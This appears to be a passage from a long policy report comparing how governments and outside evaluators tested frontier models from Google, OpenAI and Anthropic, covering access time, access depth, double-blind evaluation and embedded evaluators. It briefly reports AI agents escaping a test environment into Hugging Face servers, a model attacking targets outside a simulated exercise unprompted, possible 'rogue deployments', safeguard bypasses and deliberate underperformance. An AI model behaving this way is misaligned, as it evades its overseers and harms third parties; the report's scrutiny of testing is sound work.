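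Narayan's statement means that Google, like OpenAI, now has a confirmed government test of its flagship model for the autumn 2026 round. No such test of Claude Opus 5.5 is confirmed. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic withheld the model. By then, the American government had intervened in what companies could show to the British.

### What the institutes have published about named models

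The institutes' own reports are more useful than a confirmation that testing took place, because they describe the test and give a result that the developer did not write. In an early example, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in three domains at the end of 2024 and compared it with earlier reference models. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security did some of the evaluation. o1 performed about as well as the reference models, except that it solved additional cybersecurity challenges involving cryptography. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, cautioned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

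UK AISI has since published the more striking results. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

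These figures show that models from two companies could sometimes complete a long attack from start to finish. They are much weaker evidence of which model is better. If two models each had a 45% chance of completing the attack, their results over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the gap between 3 and 6 may be partly due to chance. A simulated network may also lack the defenders and alarms of a real one.

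In September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI published a report on a version of the model it had tested before release. In some of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked to. The finding was awkward for OpenAI because it concerned the model's conduct as well as its skill.

No known report of this kind from either institute names a Gemini model. Readers can compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the 32-step attack, because the same institute tested both, but they have no comparable figure for Google.

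### The results without names

UK AISI has tested far more models than it has written about individually. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and the institute says it was not meant to compare specific models or developers.

The tests themselves were substantial. For biology and chemistry, UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and had experts with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed the biology experts in 2024 and later beat the expert baseline by as much as 60%. In another study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of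 producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet. (The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is large even at its low end.)

Models' success rates on tests of self-replication, or copying themselves to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided doubled roughly every eight months.

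UK AISI also found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, though the effort required varied widely. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time required rose from minutes to several hours, and that protection "still varies across companies". The government does not name the companies.

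Google has long worked with UK AISI on testing, so some Gemini models are very likely among the 30. Even if the institute's charts labelled the models, many would be missing, because several charts plot only the best result so far at each date and omit any model that never took the lead.

### The American voluntary process

Google said it was taking part in a voluntary process for Gemini 4 Argon, which goes back to the executive order of June 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline in early August and was discussing next steps. The tests measure how well a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks.

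This makes the process narrower than the CAISI agreements, which cover national security risks in general as well as joint research. It's also less clear who is in charge. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and resented the growing influence of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

For Argon, "pre-release" meant before general release. Google had already begun giving the model to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Programme, according to The Indian Express, and said it was engaging with the government "while we gradually expand access". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that wider release would come only after Google finished testing with American agencies and a few trusted partners. In its quoted statement, however, Google promises to gather feedback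 from early testers and release the model "as soon as possible", without making the government's approval a condition.

Whether OpenAI and Anthropic used the same process is unconfirmed. Both welcomed the June order, and the US government has held up models from both, but those delays are poor evidence that either company joined. The administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it before the framework was finished, as Transformer reported in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were subject to export controls, which are mandatory and restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the two models were due to return after the Commerce Department gave permission.

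CAISI had little say in that decision, even though it seems to have tested the model and its director had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. So even a thorough government test may have little effect on whether a model reaches the public.

A stronger hint about OpenAI and Anthropic comes from an unnamed senior official quoted by Mint, who said that reviewing models before foreign partners receive them "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is accurate, American officials have examined the two companies' recent models, possibly through the voluntary process, the CAISI agreements or something less formal.

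### How Washington limited British access

The official was explaining a request that became public in late September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment.

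Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it, and de Zoete acknowledged the gap in his letter. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached UK AISI before release, perhaps because American officials had finished with it or the request came later.

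On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Reuters relayed the story but got no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

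Press reports of the request name OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, although a policy covering every new frontier model would also apply to Argon. Narayan said Britain had spent several weeks working with the American government and the leading companies to keep its early access.

This episode makes any count of British tests for autumn 2026 harder to interpret. A missing test of an Anthropic model from those weeks may be due to a request from the American government, so it would be unfair to treat it as a sign that the company avoids scrutiny. Anthropic had let UK AISI test earlier models and had published the flaws that the institute found.

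### How to read a missing result

No published result from either institute covers a named Gemini model. The institutes may have tested Gemini less than GPT and Claude, or they may have tested it and kept the results confidential.

The timing of the American agreements is some evidence that Google's models were tested less. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, but Google did not until May 2026, so CAISI had no announced arrangement for testing Gemini when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro came out. CAISI may have tested them anyway, since it called the new agreements an expansion of earlier partnerships and an informal test would not have needed a public agreement. But Google probably gave CAISI less access in 2025 than OpenAI did for GPT-5.

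For Britain, confidentiality is the better explanation. Google told the press in 2025 that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, a minister has confirmed the test of Argon, and the trends report shows that the institute keeps most of its results anonymous. UK AISI may also choose its subjects by how newsworthy they are. De Zoete wrote that the institute tests models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps", and its named reports of 2026 concern models with exceptional hacking skills. A Gemini model that only matched what others could already do might go through the same tests without getting a separate report.

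From June 2026 onwards, readers can infer almost nothing about any company from the lack of a published CAISI assessment. Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order, although it continued to evaluate models internally. The halt applies equally to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing research in November, according to the Associated Press. Analysts quoted by the Hindustan Times think publication is unlikely to recover if the security agencies gain more control.

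CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget by the Associated Press's estimate and closer to a sixth by Transformer's. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. The safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 don't include CAISI's findings. CAISI may have found less than UK AISI did, or it may equally have shared its findings privately, since the agreements allow for classified work.

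The governments' secrecy does not explain why Google says so little in its own safety reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have named UK AISI as a tester and listed flaws it found, apparently without harming security or their relationship with the institute. Google could at least have stated in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro whether a government institute had tested the model. Whether Google does so in its report on Argon is unconfirmed.

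## How long testers had and what access they were given

Google gave at least one outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro between three and five weeks of continuous access before release. OpenAI gave at least one tester of GPT-5 between two and three weeks. Both figures come from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, which gives no comparable figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but lists 22 September 2025 as the date UK AISI got access to an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 29 September, about seven days later.

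The figures for Google and OpenAI are rough because they come partly from the companies' own answers to a survey with fixed ranges. The survey option "more than two weeks" covers 15 to 21 days, and "more than three weeks" covers 22 to 35. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 20 days.

These figures are also maximums for a single tester. A company that gave one organisation four weeks and eight others three days each would report the same maximum as a company that gave all nine four weeks. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead covers one specific tester, and Apollo Research may have had longer with the same model. So Google's longest-serving tester had more time than OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that Google's testers typically had more.

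Calendar weeks also don't measure how much work a tester put in. When outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, some worked on it full time and others for one to three days a week. A tester working one day a week for five weeks puts in five days, half as many as a full-time tester does in two weeks.

How much time testers need depends on what they are testing. UK AISI's experts found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards in only six hours, but showing that no such way exists takes far longer. Testing whether a model behaves differently in situations that appear unmonitored also takes time, because someone has to run many scenarios and read what the model did in each.

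Nobody outside the companies has checked most of these answers. In the 2025 survey, xAI reported the most generous access, more than five weeks with a helpful-only version of its Grok 4 model. But xAI did not name its testers, so readers can't ask them whether that is true.

### The 2026 answers

Google's apparent lead in how long testers had was gone by the following year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all released between the late 2025 and autumn 2026 rounds. When asked about the longest access they gave testers, Google and OpenAI both answered more than two weeks, and Anthropic left the question blank.

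Google may have had a good reason to allow less time, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was an update and a smaller change arguably needs a shorter test. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it considered Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. How long testers had with Gemini 3 Pro is unconfirmed, so it's unclear whether Google allows more time for bigger launches.

A tester's capacity, as well as the developer's schedule, can limit outside testing. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to a longer-term assessment the two organisations had already begun.

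| Launch | Longest access for one tester | Deepest access reported | Query limits | Does the developer store the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 to 35 days | Safety filters off | Above public limits, but capped | No |
| GPT-5 | 15 to 21 days | Helpful-only model, chain of thought | Not reported | Not if the tester asks and it is feasible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 days for UK AISI, others not reported | Early snapshot | Not reported | No |
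| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 to 21 days | Safety filters off in the tester's field | Above public limits, but capped | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 to 21 days | Helpful-only model, chain of thought | Above public limits, but capped | Not if the tester asks and it is feasible |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not reported | Chain of thought | Not reported | Not reported |

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. How long outside testers had with Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and what access they were given, is unconfirmed.

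### What each level of access lets a tester find

A tester who uses the public interface sees what an ordinary user would see, with every safeguard running. This is the right kind of access for checking whether the safeguards work together. But if a request is refused, the tester can't tell whether a filter blocked it or the model itself declined, or what the model would have answered without the filter.

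With the safety filters off, testers can measure how well the model's trained refusals work on their own. Google reported that access without filters was the deepest it gave for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it specified that testers worked without the filters "relevant to their specific domain". A biologist would presumably have worked without the biology filters but might still have run into the ones for hacking. The remaining filters make little difference to a test of one field, but they could interfere with a scenario that combines two.

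A helpful-only model also lacks the trained refusals, so the tester can measure what it knows and can do. OpenAI reported giving testers this version of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though it normally provides models meant for release and gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, the organisations working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safety measures. Meta also reported giving testers a helpful-only version of its Muse Spark model. Of the three companies that answered this question in the 2026 survey, only Google switched off the filters without also providing a helpful-only model.

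Access to the chain of thought matters most to testers looking for deception, such as a model underperforming on purpose, while a biologist might not need it. OpenAI provides it to testers who require it. Anthropic gave UK AISI full access to the chain of thought of an unreleased Claude Opus 4.7 checkpoint, and UK AISI tested the model's behavior with and without reasoning. Google did not mention chain-of-thought access in its answers for either Gemini model.

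The deepest access is to the model's internals, where testers might find signs of something that does not appear in its output, for example that it has recognised a test. The Future of Life Institute ranks an interface for retraining the model without safety checks just below this. None of the three companies reported giving outsiders either kind of access for these launches, although the EU Code lists the model's internal activity as something evaluators may need to see.

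For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the monitoring models' chains of thought. An ordinary attacker would have to guess at all of this. OpenAI said the information let UK AISI test the safeguards more rigorously and find weaknesses more easily.

### Why two weeks can reveal more than five

Consider a tester who wants to know how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The tester has written 200 difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

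Suppose a tester gets five weeks with a model whose filters are off but which still refuses dangerous requests. On the first day, the model refuses 140 of 200 questions and answers 60, 45 of them correctly. Without the refusals, it could score anywhere from 23% (45 of 200), if it would get all the refused questions wrong, to 93% (185 of 200), if it would get them all right. That range is too wide to be of much use.

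The tester then spends five weeks rewording questions and trying jailbreaks. By the end, the model has answered 120 questions, 90 of them correctly, so the range has narrowed to between 45% and 85%. The model kept refusing the remaining 80, so they are probably the most dangerous questions, and the tester most wanted to measure the model's knowledge of them. Assuming that the model would do equally well on these 80 could therefore be misleading.

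Another tester gets two weeks with a helpful-only version of the model. On the first day, the model answers all 200 questions and gets 150 (75%) right. The tester can use the remaining time for harder work, such as asking the model to plan a whole procedure and then to fix the mistakes a novice would make.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found evidence that models with similar knowledge can differ in how often they refuse dangerous requests. They had no access to models without safety measures, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. The researchers then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15%.

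A tester who saw only the refusals would have judged o1 similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 had much more chemistry knowledge. That difference matters if someone later finds a jailbreak or steals the model's weights. These are old models, and Bowen and colleagues present their case study as a demonstration rather than a formal safety evaluation, but the distinction between what a model refuses and the knowledge it has also applies to newer models.

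In Google's defence, testers can get round refusals by asking milder questions that draw on the same knowledge, so five weeks with a model that refuses can still be useful. This works fairly well for factual questions, but less well for planning an attack from start to finish, because that request is hard to disguise. How often Gemini refused its outside testers is unconfirmed. If it rarely did, having no helpful-only model would have made little difference to their testing.

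A tester with access only to the helpful-only version would not learn whether the released model's safeguards hold. The strongest arrangement is therefore the one OpenAI described for GPT-5, in which the same organisations tested the model with and without its safety measures.

### Query limits and data retention

Caps on queries can undo some of the benefit of a long test. Suppose an attack gets through a model's safeguards once in every thousand attempts. A tester limited to 300 attempts has about a 26% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who can make 3,000 has a 95% chance. A patient attacker with many accounts might make far more attempts than either tester.

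Google and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they limited their testers, but less tightly than the public or business customers. Google sets the limit according to the tester's needs and the type of evaluation, and both companies said that it can depend on what is technically feasible. Neither published a number, so it's impossible to tell whose limits were higher.

Google made the firmest statement on data retention, telling the Future of Life Institute in both years that it does not log or keep the inputs or outputs of outside testing before release. Anthropic said in 2025 that outside evaluations used settings that prevent storage. OpenAI offers zero data retention when a tester requests it and it is technically feasible, which OpenAI warned is not always the case for new models or products.

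Google's rule may protect testers less than it seems to, because it allows them to share prompts and responses with Google where both sides agree. Google's own experts reviewed the raw data from the outside tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example. There are good reasons to share, since a developer can't fix a problem it can't see. But a tester that gives Google its questions can no longer be sure that they will be new to the next Gemini.

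### Google's double-blind pilot

If a model has already been exposed to the test questions, perhaps through its training data, a good score means very little. Researchers call this problem benchmark contamination. A developer can reduce the risk by promising not to store prompts, but the tester has to trust it to keep that promise. The alternative is for the developer to give the tester the model's weights, which are its most valuable property.

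Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe Google's attempt to avoid both problems. In the pilot, AVERI and then the Singapore AI Safety Institute each tested a Gemini model without Google seeing their questions or them seeing the model's weights. They used PySyft, software from the organisation OpenMined that handles the submission, approval and running of such evaluations. In outline, an evaluation of this kind works as follows:

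1. The evaluator prepares its questions and submits the code that will put them to the model.
2. Google and the evaluator both approve the code. This matters because malicious or careless code could copy out the questions or the weights.
3. The secure enclave, which runs in Google's cloud, supplies cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, so that both sides can check it before they send anything secret.
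4. Google's weights and the evaluator's questions enter the enclave.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, where neither side can look.
6. The answers leave in encrypted form, and the evaluator decrypts and grades them.

The tester no longer has to rely on Google's word that nobody kept the questions. This could be especially useful to government institutes. UK AISI, for example, has private sets of biology and chemistry questions that would lose their value if a developer trained on them, and a state body might have classified questions that it couldn't send to a company. Isaac and colleagues say the method matters most in cybersecurity and government testing. They call the pilot a world first for a proprietary model of this class, and if that's right, Google is ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic here.

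OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* uses a generous label for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been available for about a year. A flagship model is much larger, and the pilot doesn't show that the method would be practical for one in the few weeks before a launch.

The evaluators' benchmarks were confidential by design, so readers can't inspect the questions to judge their quality. Code approved in advance is also a poor fit for an expert who wants to read one answer before devising the next attack. The enclave runs on Google's cloud service, so the tester still has to trust the technology of the company whose model it is testing.

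The pilot also did not give the testers deeper access. They sent questions and read answers, as they could have through an ordinary interface. If a model refused half the questions in a double-blind test, the questions would be fully protected, but the tester would still have to guess how the model could have answered the ones it refused.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this incident to argue that testing a nearly finished model for a few weeks is the wrong approach, because the trouble started much earlier in development and no test of the final version could have caught it.

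Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An outsider who sends questions to an interface can't check that. Apollo Research has a stake in this, since it has been preparing to do embedded work itself, but the argument is good.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team the employee-like access it had pledged the month before (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. The size of METR's team and the length of its stay are unconfirmed.

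The companies were wary of embedded evaluators leaving with their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the talks covered who controls publication, as well as two possible safeguards. One was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators at work. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. The second seems reasonable for protecting secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and it would leave fewer available. Being watched could also discourage evaluators from following up suspicions about the employees watching them.

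Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months under an OpenAI pilot announced in November, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is more than five times as long as any outside tester had access to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 before release. The Apollo team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

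The other engagements vary a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, which goes beyond anything OpenAI reported for its launches. However, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

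The access still falls short of an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and can choose which staff the team speaks to. OpenAI must also approve in advance which models and documents Transluce can use and which researchers it can meet. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms it cites come from the announcements.) According to Zvi, the assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

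Some limits on a first pilot are understandable, since few companies would let outsiders read everything at first. OpenAI says it designed the rules, with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Still, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company "over small improvements to access" after Altman had made the pledge.

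Time can also run short inside a company, because there is much more to read. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. Four months should help, but six people still can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write.

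Even with better access, test results can be hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can study how a model behaved in real use inside the company, as well as in invented scenarios. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions.

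### Whether Google has matched the pledges

Google has made no known pledge to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included Anthropic's pledge in an essay, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded on 12 September. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through, as quoted in Río Negro's *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*. The White House accord doesn't require employee-level access.

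But Google has let outsiders see more than its survey answers suggest. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The companies also gave METR unpublished information, for example about how they use the models internally. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without any human knowing.

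This test covered internal use, a part of development that Apollo Research says ordinary testing misses. It was not tied to the launch of a particular Gemini model, and METR did not have a team permanently inside Google. Still, Google does not refuse all deeper scrutiny, since it took part several months before Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges.

Hassabis would rather have a US-led standards body test the most advanced models from every company. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that companies couldn't tailor their models to them. Once the system had been shown to work, passing the tests could become a condition of release in the United States.

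A common body would have advantages over embedded evaluators because it would apply the same tests to every company, and a developer couldn't drop an evaluator it found inconvenient. But the body doesn't exist yet, whereas METR has already started work at Anthropic. The plan also concentrates on the weeks before release, so it would do less about models that misbehave during development. In the meantime, Google could adopt the 30-day period for its own outside testers, which would give them more time than any of them had with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

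## Whether the tests came before release and used the released model

Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public on 25 March 2025. Google confirmed this to TIME in August, after months of not saying whether any government had tested the model. UK AISI could still find flaws for Google to fix, but its results came too late to affect the release decision.

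An outside test can inform the decision to release a model only if it finishes beforehand and the version tested is close enough to the one the public receives. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each fallen short of this in some way.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, date by date

The dates below come from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, TIME and Fortune.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What the public knew about outside testing |
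|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, free to anyone, with no safety report | Nothing |
| 3 April | Explained that it had published no report because the release was experimental | Nothing |
| 9 April | Had still not answered questions about government testing | Nothing |
| 16 April | Published a short model card | Nothing |
| 28 April | Published a longer version with details of specific tests | Outside testers had taken part |
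| Late June | Published a technical report | The risks that outsiders had examined, but no names |
| 29 August | Replied to British lawmakers through the press | Four testers' names, and that UK AISI got the model after release |

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's explanation on 3 April. She said that Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model and publishes a model card when the production version launches. She also said Google had already run safety tests. But a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its free users. They number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME, far more than in the kind of small trial for which this policy would be reasonable. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

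The label "experimental" also marked little technical difference. Google explained in a footnote to the May edition of the model card that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was the experimental version of 25 March. So on 16 April Google documented, under another name, the same model that it had treated as too experimental for a safety report on 3 April.

Google said it had tested the model before release. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote a 2 April statement in which Google mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" but no outside tester. People outside the team that develops the model run Google's assurance evaluations, but they may still work for the company.

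It is less clear when Google tested for severe risks. Google wrote in the May card that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. This reasoning depends on alert thresholds, which Google sets well below the CCLs. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the CCL. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the CCL. It is unconfirmed whether Google knew this on 25 March.

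Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, offered two explanations for the thin model card of 16 April, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all of its users. Google's own account fits the second explanation better, since it said the fuller report would come when the model family became generally available.

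In the same August reply, a Google spokesperson told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were also among the outside experts who received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Including UK AISI, Google had then named four testers of the model to the press. The Future of Life Institute lists two for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Google named more testers than Anthropic in that round if statements to the press count. However, Google gave the names five months after release and not in a safety report.

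It is unconfirmed when the other three received the model. The Future of Life Institute records that outside testers had Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview 05-06", the version that Google dated 6 May, and that one of them had 22 to 35 days of continuous access before deployment. If that access was to the May version and ran up to 6 May, it began between 1 and 14 April, when the public was already using the March version. Google may also have counted the days back from the general release of the finished model. In either case, the three to five weeks of access that seemed to put Google ahead of OpenAI may not have come before 25 March.

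### Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

PauseAI accuses Google of breaking two of the commitments it signed in Seoul. It says Google violated the spirit of Commitment I, on assessing risks before deployment, by publishing its first safety report weeks after release and omitting outside testing from it. It also says Google explicitly violated Commitment VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders, by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. In April, Google called the suggestion that it had reneged on its promises "inaccurate", and in August it said it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments.

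The charge under Commitment I is the weaker of the two. The commitment asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so a company can release a model without any and still comply. Google broke it only if the release of 25 March counts as deployment, outside evaluation was appropriate for this model, and Google had no outside results to consider by that date. There is a good case that outside evaluation was appropriate, since Google advertised the model as beating its rivals and had given earlier Gemini models to UK AISI. But nobody outside Google and its testers knows whether, for example, Apollo Research had the model in early March. PauseAI's complaint about late publication also fits this commitment poorly, because the words it quotes are about assessing risks, not publishing the assessment.

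Google's defence succeeds if any one of these points is wrong. Google could argue that an experimental release is not a deployment, or that its internal tests were enough for a model at that stage. The footnote about the two names makes the first argument hard to accept. On the second, the text lets the company judge whether its tests were enough.

Commitment VIII does not contain the words "as appropriate", so Google cannot rely on them and would have to argue about timing or detail instead. The commitment, as quoted, sets no deadline and does not mention individual models. Google kept its promise if a company may explain the role of outsiders months later, or only in general terms. If a company must do so when it releases a model, or at least when someone asks directly, Google broke its promise in April and partly made up for it in August.

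The broader promise of transparency has an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It is hard to see how this could cover a government institute's name, which Google later gave to journalists. If UK AISI had not yet received the model on 9 April, Google could have complied by saying so in one sentence.

The critics therefore have the better argument on Commitment VIII, though they need to read a deadline into it. This matters for the lawmakers' letter, which relies mainly on that commitment. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories themselves acknowledge that third-party evaluation was due "as appropriate". Their complaint is that Google did not disclose what had happened. (The press reported 60 signatories, and the campaign's page now lists 63.)

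According to Nolan and Kahn, Google separately promised in the White House commitments of 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the safety evaluations conducted. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. This pledge also had no stated deadline, but it covered public releases, which leaves less room to exempt experimental ones.

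The letter asked Google for three things:

- a definition of deployment under which a publicly accessible model counts as deployed
- a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models
- for each release, the names of the government agencies and other outside testers, with the exact dates of their testing

Google did not commit to any of these requests in its statement to Fortune and TIME. The requests are still a useful standard for OpenAI and Anthropic.

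### Late and missing reports at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Google also took 22 days to publish the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a month after Deep Research. Both companies said they had done their safety testing before release.

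In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and published no safety report for it. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan object that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose risks it had found to be below the level that would have prevented release. Without a new report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded that level.

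Still, the wording of the White House pledge gives OpenAI a better defence for GPT-4.1 than it gives Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pledge covered releases that advanced the state of the art, and OpenAI did not claim that GPT-4.1 did. Deep Research is a closer parallel to Google's case, although it was not a new flagship. OpenAI published its reports on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 when it launched those models.

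There is no confirmed case of Anthropic publishing a report late or failing to publish one in 2025 or 2026. The journalists who covered Google's delay also named OpenAI, Meta and xAI for publishing late, with little detail or not at all, but did not name Anthropic. This is some evidence, though not proof, that Anthropic published on time. It is also unconfirmed whether any of OpenAI's 2026 reports were late.

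Google received most of the criticism partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google for this reason, but was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies. By the lawmakers' standard, OpenAI would also have failed with Deep Research and GPT-4.1, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published exact dates for every outside test. Google's case was unusual because it combined a flagship model, an audience of hundreds of millions and a refusal to answer a simple question about governments.

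### Testing after staff have started to use the model

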